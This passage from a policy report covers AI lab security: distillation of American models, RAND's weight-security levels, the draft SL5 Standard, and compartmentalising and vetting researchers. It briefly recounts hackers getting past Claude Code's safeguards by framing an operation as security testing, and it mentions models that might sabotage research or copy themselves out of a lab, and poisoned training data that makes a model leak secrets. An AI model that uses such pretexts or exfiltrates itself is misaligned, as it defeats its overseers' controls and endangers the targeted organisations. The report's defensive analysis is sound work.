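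Still, the labs can see their own traffic, and the accusations are specific about the models and periods involved, so large-scale distillation probably took place. Whether to call it theft is a separate question. The American government defends ordinary distillation. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios calls it vital to open innovation and objects only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The Chinese charge of double standards also has some basis, because artists, authors and publishers are suing the American labs for training on their work without permission.

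How much the companies gained is harder to establish than how much they copied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us". A student model does need a better teacher, at least for what it learns by distillation. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on defence policy, worries that a follower can keep its gains from each generation and use them to speed up its own research. It cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. This report later considers how close all this has brought Chinese models to American ones, as part of a question about leads.

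Distillation may also put unguarded models in more hands, even when nobody has taken the original model's weights. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a developer who collects answers about code and mathematics has no need to collect refusals. If the developer then releases the new model for anyone to download, people whom the American lab would have turned away gain access to some of the original's abilities.

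State hackers can also use a lab's products without stealing them. According to The Cipher Brief, in September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an operation against about 30 organisations. They got round the tool's safeguards partly by presenting the work as routine security testing. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers.

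Locking down the weights would not stop distillation as long as the lab kept selling access to the model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the measures the agencies recommend. They want providers to check customers' identities more strictly, watch for accounts that run day and night, and share warning signs with each other. They also suggest giving suspected distillers shorter reasoning or a weaker model without telling them. Providers will sometimes suspect honest customers, who will then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies want labs to tell safety researchers about such changes, but labs first have to identify those researchers.

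The only sure defence is to keep the best models off the market. That would be a much stricter lockdown, and the lab would lose the revenue that pays for its research.

### Whether silence means safety

If nobody has reported a theft of frontier weights, how much should that reassure anyone? It depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a probability *p* that a state has stolen such weights, and that a theft would have become public by now with probability *d*. If no report has appeared, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a theft to

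*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose a person starts with a 50 percent estimate that a theft has occurred. If nine in ten thefts would have become public by now (*d* = 0.9), the lack of public reports lowers the estimate to about 9 percent. If only two in ten would have (*d* = 0.2), the estimate falls only to about 44 percent, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured *d*.

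*d* is probably low, because the lab has to notice the theft and someone then has to make it public. A company that hopes to sell shares has little wish to announce that its main asset has been copied, and an intelligence agency may prefer to watch the thief. Ding was not especially careful and stored the stolen files on his own employer's cloud service, yet 22 months passed between his first uploads and the indictment of March 2024. Courts mostly see the thieves who get caught, and a skilled intelligence service would leave fewer traces. On Ding's timetable, a theft from early 2025 might not have become public until the end of 2026.

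If the agencies are right about the distillation campaigns, though, the Chinese companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were questioning. A company with the weights of Claude Fable 5 could question its own copy without account limits or monitoring, so it would have much less reason to use false accounts and resellers. An intelligence service might still have the weights and be keeping them to itself, or someone might have stolen an older model that is no longer worth copying. But the lead argument is mostly about rivals who use what they steal to build better models, and weights that stay inside an intelligence service help those rivals less.

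Several people close to the industry are much more confident that spies are at work. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has said he is 90 percent certain that they have already infiltrated the big labs. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." Harris and Harris reached a similar conclusion about China from sources they do not name. Coxon and Watt may well be right, but spies could be on the staff without having stolen a model. Most employees don't need to copy the weights to do their jobs, so a spy might learn a great deal about training methods without ever getting access to the weights.

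The lack of known thefts should still lower the estimate at least slightly. If it were treated as a sign of the thieves' skill, both a report of theft and the absence of one would support a lockdown, and no evidence could count against it. Requiring labs to report intrusions to an independent body, which could publish the number of confirmed thefts after a delay, would make *d* larger and the absence of reports more informative. This would not catch thefts that the labs themselves miss, but it would cost far less than a lockdown and could start before anyone had settled whether a lockdown was necessary.

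## Keeping a state from stealing model weights

In 2024 RAND concluded that no lab could yet protect model weights from the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It described the measures such protection would consist of, leaving out any that would need novel research. Since then a group of security specialists has turned RAND's highest security level into a draft standard, and the American government has started work on a narrower standard. Experts disagree about whether any of these measures would stop a state.

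### Thirty-eight ways to reach a file

RAND began by compiling 38 *attack vectors*, or ways to reach the weights and copy them, from its interviews and published sources. It included a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully somewhere, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely in the near future, or if several of them vouched for real cases that were not public.

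| Class of attack | Vectors | What the class covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software, including flaws its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stolen, guessed or exposed logins |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weak or deliberately weakened encryption and login systems |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes and less secure copies of the data |
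| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, signals that equipment gives off, and ways into disconnected networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion and agents who apply for jobs |

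The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic protection. Eight of the 38 vectors got the lowest score for every class up to OC3 (criminal groups and insiders) but a higher score for states. A company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered those eight.

RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest security level where the attacker could carry out the attack that the defence counters. The scores are less reliable than they look, because most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors and some gave remarks instead of numbers. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked at frontier labs and six were government information security specialists, so few of them are likely to have seen state operations from the inside.

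A lab that defends well against one class of attack can still lose its weights to another. For example, a state could steal the weights from a lab with excellent software security if someone left a second copy on a poorly protected server.

### One file at five levels

A frontier model's weights might fill a one-terabyte file, a modest size even in 2024. Each security level includes everything from the levels below it. The lab's rules for this file change at each level as follows.

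| Level | Where the file may sit | Who may reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Mainly in a commercial cloud, with basic encryption | Groups of employees who need it |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on a laptop | The relevant development team, using hardware security keys |
| SL3 | In a few central places, on machines with no less secure uses | About 100 people through an interface that limits output, 50 on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies |
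| SL4 | In a physically separate setup with hardware limits on outgoing data | Users of a few simple interfaces; not even two people together can enter without further approval |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or in a sealed device that cannot output the file | Authorised staff, never alone |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good standard practice. At SL1 the lab requires a second proof of identity at login, installs updates within weeks and records who opened the weights. At SL2 it also hires outsiders to test its defences and searches its network for stray copies. Researchers on the right team can still read all the weights at SL2, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest remaining risks. If Thiergart was right in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, those labs did not meet even SL2 for those copies.

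At SL3 the same researcher can no longer open the file directly. She can send the model a question, or an adjustment for further training, and get the result back through software that the security team has checked. An engineer who needs more freedom can work on a server that strictly limits how much data can leave it, or on an isolated network in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work don't meet these requirements because they give the user full access to the weights.

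At SL4 the lab stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It delays changes to the code that guards the weights for at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with control of a few employees' accounts can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The security team grows to about a hundred people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level hackers, and can veto product decisions that would weaken security.

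The lab also uses *confidential computing*, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this measure, although in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical attacks.

At SL5, armed guards protect the file, and the lab keeps no backup method for recovering a lost key, since a thief could use it too. For models that customers or staff use, RAND proposes a new kind of *hardware security module*, a sealed device that uses a secret without revealing it. Companies already keep important encryption keys in such modules. A version for AI would let people run and adjust the model but would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND didn't know of anyone who had built one.

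The number of *independent security layers* also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. If an attacker had a 30 percent chance of defeating each layer, and the layers were independent, the chance of defeating all of them would be 9 percent with two layers, under 1 percent with four and under 0.01 percent with eight. Real systems are unlikely to do this well, because a bribed administrator or a flawed chip could defeat several layers at once. If there were a 2 percent chance that such a failure defeated every layer, adding more layers would not bring the risk below 2 percent.

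### Why a file is easier to stop than an idea

The terabyte file could leave an unrestricted network within hours. For SL4, RAND suggests that hardware limit all data leaving the protected setup to about 5 percent of the file's size per year. At that rate, copying the whole file would take twenty years. Because hardware enforces the limit, it holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside.

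A thief may not need the whole file. A model often works well with its weights rounded to shorter numbers, and parts of some models may be useful on their own. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, which cuts the twenty years to two. That still gives the lab time to notice the theft, and the model time to become dated.

By contrast, a ten-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through the same connection in about six seconds and look like any other message. An engineer could also memorise it and walk out of the building. A limit on outgoing data would stop neither, so labs need other measures to protect algorithmic insights.

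The limit has to be set carefully. At SL3, RAND suggests keeping total output from the restricted server below 1 percent of the file per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte file. It also suggests that approved researchers could each receive a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. But someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60 percent of the file. The two suggestions are compatible only if the file is about 60 terabytes or larger.

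A strict limit also makes a model harder to sell. Five percent of a terabyte per year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or some 260 words of plain text, which all the customers using that copy would have to share. The lab could run more copies in separate setups, but then it would have to guard each one, and a thief with access to several could steal the weights faster. RAND records a heated debate among its experts. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both sides could be right about different uses, since an experiment that returns a few numbers needs far less output than a chatbot with millions of users.

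The method also depends on models staying large. If a model of a few gigabytes became dangerous, a data limit loose enough for normal work might let a thief copy it out within days. Someone with physical access to the machines can also avoid the network by copying a terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive. The higher levels therefore combine the data limit with guards, searches and bans on personal devices.

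### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public plan for the top level is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group, founded a year earlier, brings together government specialists, data centre operators and security engineers from frontier labs.

The draft is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements, or *controls*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls leave blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of these and adds guidance, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. For example, one control requires organisations to prevent data from being smuggled out, and the overlay adds that labs should do this with a physical limit on bandwidth.

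The draft covers ten families of controls: access control, configuration management, identification and authentication, physical protection, programme management, personnel, acquisition, supply chain, communications protection and system integrity. Version 0.1 is deliberately limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves the mapping of most existing high-security requirements to later versions.

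Under this design, the terabyte file would sit in a *Weight Enclave*, a group of machines in a single facility that run only approved and cryptographically signed code. The enclave is part of a larger network that can link several sites but has no connection to the internet. Researchers must write their code outside the enclave and have it tested and signed before it runs there. They receive the results over a connection with a bandwidth limit set in hardware. Experiments that don't need the weights run in the larger network, where the rules are looser. To save bandwidth, the lab might discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the final answer.

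The rooms follow the US government's rules for handling its most sensitive intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and wireless equipment is banned.

The design is mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling it. Their network has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab couldn't offer the protected model to online customers from inside it. Keeping customers off the model would also end distillation through their accounts.

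The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months. Most participants in the Berkeley workshop poll doubted that anyone could move so fast. The plan is meant to solve this by having labs do the slow work first. A lab would have to put up suitable buildings and influence the design of its chips years before it knew whether it would need them. This resembles Nevo's optionality, but the preparation is expensive.

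SL5 security may also come too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and the SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before reaching SL5.

### Problems the standard leaves open

Suitable chips may not be ready in time. Thiergart and colleagues want each *accelerator*, the specialised chip that trains or runs a model, to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer it is plugged into. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks. Checking each operation separately isn't enough, because an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data. The draft mentions a 2024 research design that keeps the main processor out of the protected system and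 checks the order of operations. But chipmakers need years to add such features, so labs have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

Training one model across several sites is another problem, because the machines repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the weights themselves. A connection slow enough to prevent theft of the weights is too slow for these updates. The draft requires labs to carry anything larger than the limit between enclaves on encrypted physical media. It speculates that some forms of training might manage with one delivery a day, but accepts that the rule might make training across sites infeasible. It also leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be secured against a state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

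Besides stealing the weights, an adversary could hide harmful patterns in a lab's outside training data, and the authors say that reliably detecting these would take research breakthroughs. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The standard addresses models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, but so far it relies on the defences against spies and has none specific to misaligned AI.

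### NIST's narrower draft

The American government's work is at an earlier stage. In July, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments until September 25. The draft responds to the government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST already has security guidance for scientific supercomputers, and the draft examines where AI data centres differ from these and would need additional guidance.

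One approach divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. Its storage systems often take in data from outside and may share models with other parties, as ordinary commercial systems do. In the SL5 design, a lab would screen incoming data in a separate area and allow no live connection to the outside.

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a related project, although a state could attack through any of them. The guidance is voluntary for private companies. It lays some groundwork for a standard, but following it completely would not be enough for a lab to reach SL5.

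### How far the labs have got

The SL5 Task Force says that current best practice at frontier labs does not reach SL5. A particular lab's level is harder to determine because RAND meant its levels as rough benchmarks and created no certification process. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief would certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

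In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework, which commit the labs to protecting models according to how dangerous they are. RAND noted that such policies often define their levels by the attackers a model should withstand. This is useful, but RAND found in 2024 that the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for the security measures. A company can promise to resist a certain attacker without telling outsiders, for instance, how many people can copy the weights or how fast data can leave the building.

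People from the labs helped write the newer plan. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former chief at Google DeepMind, but add that being listed doesn't mean endorsing the document. So the labs' security staff know what SL5 might involve, but their help doesn't commit the companies to building it.

### Can anyone stop a state?

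RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impossible. The measures that would most harm productivity and company culture were the most controversial.

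SL3 seems unlikely to be enough to stop a state, because eight attack vectors are feasible only for states. SL3 also has just two independent layers, and a leading intelligence service may know of many software flaws that nobody else does.

Pessimists can point to RAND's list of well-defended organisations that attackers have breached, which includes American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. But neither case shows what would happen to a huge file behind a hardware limit, because the hacking tools that leaked from the agencies were probably small next to a frontier model, and the famous attack on Iran was sabotage rather than theft. The public record can't settle the question, because nobody outside government knows how the best-protected systems have fared against the best attackers. Hiring skilled hackers to test a lab's defences wouldn't reproduce a real OC5 operation.

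No security is strictly state-proof, since even SL5, as RAND defines it, comes with no guarantee. But RAND's 2026 data centre study found that a much stronger defence for one large file looks feasible, at least for running a finished model. Protecting the file throughout training is less certain, and defending the model against sabotage through poisoned data is even less certain. A lab can realistically make theft harder. A state that once needed only to hack a few accounts would have to recruit several insiders, corrupt a supplier or get past armed guards, all of which take time and risk exposure.

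The cost of each operation matters more when a state can try repeatedly. If each serious operation against a lab has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50 percent at the fourteenth attempt. Leading states can afford many standard operations (OC4) but very few top-priority ones (OC5). A lab at SL4 should stop most standard operations, so a state that really wants the weights may have to use one of its few top-priority operations.

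This is a good reason to take the middle levels seriously even if SL5 never works. SL3 is also the first level designed to stop insiders and well-organised criminals, who might sell a model or use it themselves, and a lab can reach it while still selling access to its models. SL5 includes all the measures in the middle levels, so a lab aiming for SL5 needs them too. RAND generally advises labs to get one level working properly before investing in the next, but a lab that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest parts of the higher ones early.

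## Keeping research methods secret: separating and vetting researchers

An engineer can memorize a training recipe and take it out of the lab despite any limit on data transfers, so a lab that wants to keep such methods secret has to control people more than machines. It can divide knowledge so that no one person or system holds all of it (*compartmentalization*), and it can vet and monitor whoever holds each part. Governments have done both for decades, with mixed results. People who fail vetting, or refuse to undergo it, may also take their skills elsewhere.

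### Forty-four ways for an idea to get out

The most detailed public plan is in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built the study around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts individually. Most of the twenty worked in some branch of security. Three specialised in human intelligence, which is spying through people, and only one in AI research.

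The study lists 44 attack vectors. Thirty-eight carry over from RAND's earlier list for model weights, since someone who breaks into a lab's network can copy documents as well as models. The other six are new:

- former employees who take what they know with them
- *elicitation*, where a spy steers a friendly conversation until the other person gives something away
- watching or listening from outside the building
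- recording devices hidden inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later passes on secrets

Apart from the poisoned data, these attacks work because a person can see, hear or repeat an idea. None of them would get a terabyte file out of a building. Elicitation works especially well on AI researchers, because they like to talk about their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

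The experts rated using human sources and exploiting weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. A hobbyist can befriend a former employee or find a password that someone left in public code. Only three of the twenty experts worked in human intelligence, so the ratings don't just reflect specialists promoting their own field. It is hard to tell how far human sources outranked everything else, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores contains an illustrative story instead.

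### Dr. Chen asks a question

The story follows Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at a fictional frontier lab. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data. If the lab has no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the lab encrypts and logs its messages, but anyone with a staff login can still open the recipe.

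At ISL2, Chen can't open the other team's files. She asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, and the leader sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different data, which is all she needed. Only custom and managers' judgement keep the rest from her, but a thief who takes over her account no longer gets the recipe.

ISL3 formalises the custom. Each team's secrets become a compartment with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone from the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. Other software learns what Chen normally does on the network and reports unusual behaviour. The lab screened her background before hiring her, doesn't let her use her own devices for research, and sometimes checks her desk.

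At ISL4, the rules also cover a researcher's life outside the office. She must report any relationship that might expose her to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. The lab reviews her papers and online posts if they might touch on sensitive work. She can work remotely only from a few approved locations, and guards may search her bag when she leaves the office. A security team compares her door records, travel, meetings and messages. If she asks for a research summary, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked.

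At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through administrators who may not see the technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and the lab hands it over on a physical storage device under a two-person rule. She can't work from home or talk about her research outside the secure area, even face to face, and she may have to live on or beside the site. She can belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time.

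Only staff who have been cleared by a single country, or vetted in an equivalent way, can also see the most protected insights, which aren't routinely shared with foreign nationals. A *security clearance* is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see secret information. The American government normally grants one only to citizens. The story doesn't give Chen's nationality, but if she is a foreign citizen, she would probably have to move to other work at this point.

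### What smaller circles achieve

The benefit of smaller circles is easy to estimate. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one employee in a thousand would pass secrets to a foreign state. If *n* people know a recipe, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

That is about 86 percent if 2,000 people know it and about 5 percent if 50 do. These headcounts are close to Aschenbrenner's. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens at any one lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

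The estimate assumes that traitors turn up at random, which understates the risk. A spy service that learns who the fifty are can concentrate on them, and labs make recruiters' work easier when they list hundreds of authors on a paper. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper and offered them senior jobs.

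Some labs already limit which researchers can learn about new methods. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sharply reduced the number of people with access to its new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. These measures are closer to the middle of RAND's scale than to the security of a weapons programme.

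Separation works well for Chen because she knows what to ask, but it works badly when two teams each have half of an idea and neither knows about the other half. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the ISL5 rule of one top compartment per person particularly hampers AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. Even if the lab carefully separates everyone else, a few leaders will know secrets from many compartments because they have to decide which projects to fund and how to fit the results together.

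AI systems can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant that can read a lab's entire codebase may suggest lines from one team's secret work to a programmer on another team. At ISL4, developers who work with sensitive insights may not use assistants that send data to an outside company. A frontier lab can run its own assistant, but it still has to limit the assistant's access to what the person using it is allowed to see. Compartments depend more on this limit as the lab hands more of its research to AI systems.

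### Where the experts split

The workshop participants agreed that labs need compartments and protection against insiders. They also largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, which are close to ordinary good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs could reach ISL3 and still be recognisable as companies, since defence contractors and firms in other regulated industries already follow similar rules.

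Experts disagreed about the expensive measures beyond that. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential against states. Both positions make sense, because people who defend companies mostly deal with stolen passwords and unpatched software, while people who have worked in intelligence know of operations that never become public. An outsider can't easily tell how often a state would eavesdrop by measuring a window's vibrations when it could hire a former employee.

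The experts also disagreed about productivity. Supporters of strict measures admitted that these would greatly reduce it, and critics mostly admitted that strong protection required them, but they differed over whether the secrets were worth the lost research. The answer depends on how much research a lab would lose, which remains a guess because a group with only one AI researcher is not well placed to judge it.

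### What secrecy did for the atomic bomb

Supporters of a lockdown often point to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner's example starts earlier, in 1939, when the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard was urging colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission in case Nazi Germany used their results. Niels Bohr, a leading physicist, insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Szilard's early appeals failed, partly because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. A voluntary agreement like this works only if every capable laboratory joins.

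In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. His result suggested that graphite could serve as a *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked him not to publish. Fermi angrily called the idea absurd but eventually gave in. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no published American figure to check against, and they turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner, who relies on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks this mistake "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

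That probably overstates the effect of Fermi's silence. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, has shown that German officials had evidence that impurities had spoiled Bothe's graphite. They thought pure enough graphite would cost too much and that they could get heavy water from occupied Norway. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Fermi's silence may have delayed the German project, but Germany also chose not to attempt a bomb on an American scale.

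The episode is still good evidence that withholding a single number can matter. A rival would have learned from Fermi's result that it was making a mistake, and learning which approaches fail can be valuable in AI research too. But a few scientists kept this secret by persuading each other, without clearances, guards or compartments. The closest equivalent on RAND's scale is the need-to-know custom of ISL2.

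The Manhattan Project had all the stricter security measures. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. This worked well at the giant factories in Tennessee and Washington State, where most workers learned what they had been making only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. But at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that they had to discuss problems across divisions, and he held regular meetings for them to do so.

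The most damaging spies were at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. So did Theodore Hall, an American physicist whom the Manhattan Project recruited at 18. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

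Vetting failed differently in the two cases. Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party, and a better investigation could have found that out, but the Americans accepted a British assurance that he was reliable. Hall had little in his past for an investigator to find, and a check at hiring couldn't have caught him because he hadn't yet decided to spy. He approached Soviet officials himself, months after he started work, out of fear of an American monopoly on the bomb.

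A frontier lab looks more like Los Alamos than like the Manhattan Project's factories. Dividing research into compartments could keep a method secret from most of the lab's employees, contractors and cleaners, which is worth doing. It would do less to prevent leaks from the small group who understand how the pieces fit together, and a foreign state would be most interested in that group.

### Trading firms keep secrets without clearances

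Aschenbrenner's second example comes from the private sector. Firms such as Jane Street make money from mathematical trading strategies, and several people told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough information to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet these firms still keep their edge. He concludes that AI labs could do much better against ordinary economic espionage without any government help.

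Most labs can learn more from this comparison than from the atomic bomb project, since a trading firm is also a private company full of well-paid specialists whom rivals want to hire. But trading firms' secrets sometimes get out. In 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and the hedge fund that had hired them, accusing them of taking a lucrative strategy for trading Indian options. They denied it, and the parties settled. Lists of such failures leave out firms that lost a secret without noticing or without suing.

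Trading firms also have tools that labs lack. Many pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, during which a strategy may lose its value. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Trading firms also worry mostly about theft by other firms, which they can sue. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that trading firms' methods would stop a determined state. For that he wants clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", which few researchers would accept from a private employer.

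In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't specify whether this means checking names in government files or putting lab staff through full clearances. A file check would be much less disruptive, but it would give a company less information about someone it had doubts about.

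### Whom vetting drives away

Rules on nationality would affect much of the field. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from MacroPolo, a former American think tank on China, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, and conference authors are a different population from lab employees. Some of the 38 percent have since become American citizens and could apply for a clearance. Still, a lab that closed its best projects to Chinese nationals would exclude a large share of the people qualified to work on them.

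Mint reports that several members of the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Suspicion can also fall on groups with no connection to China. Key4biz reports that some technology companies have discussed no longer sending single male employees to conferences abroad, because foreign intelligence services might try to seduce them.

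The closest precedent for a campaign against Chinese spying among researchers is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its aim was to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding ties to Chinese employers or funders from the agencies that paid for their research. Several of these cases failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

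*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, identified 77 cases from court records and the department's announcements. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants had Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. That conviction rate makes the programme look weaker than it was, because some defendants were hackers in China, beyond the reach of American courts, and others were still awaiting trial. The department ended the initiative after reviewing it. It found no racial bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the initiative's name had helped create a perception of bias.

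Xie, Lin and colleagues measured the effect on researchers in *Caught in the Crossfire* (PNAS, 2023). Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and about six in ten had considered leaving the United States or felt pressure to. Of those who had held federal grants, about 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Addresses on millions of scientific papers also showed a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from America back to China.

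Frightened people are more likely to answer a survey about fear, and not everyone who considers moving does so. Chinese universities were also offering better salaries and laboratories in those years, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere, so the initiative can't account for the whole increase in departures. The results are still worrying for security, because a scientist who goes home can legally take along years of American know-how, which may include methods that no spy could have stolen.

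Vetting has backfired before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military projects. In 1950 the American government withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist ties. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile programme. His case shows how much harm a single wrong decision can do, though one case can't show that vetting usually backfires.

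There is little evidence from the frontier labs themselves. In October 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind partly because he objected to Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation. He said his other reasons mattered more, and he joined another Western lab, so China gained nothing. He also objected to statements rather than to vetting. But requiring researchers like him to report their relatives and ask permission to visit them could well matter more to them than the statements did to him.

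### Conduct or origin

A lab can investigate only a limited number of people, so it has to choose whom to focus on. It could treat everyone from a rival country as a risk, or it could watch for suspicious behaviour, such as staff downloading files they don't need for their work.

The numbers in this example are invented. A group of labs employs 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are of Chinese origin. Ten of the 10,000 are spies, six in the Chinese-origin group and four outside it. An alarm based only on behaviour flags half of the spies and 1 percent of innocent employees.

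| Who comes under suspicion | People flagged | Spies among them | Spies missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone of Chinese origin | 2,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Anyone who sets off the alarm | about 105 | 5 | 5 |
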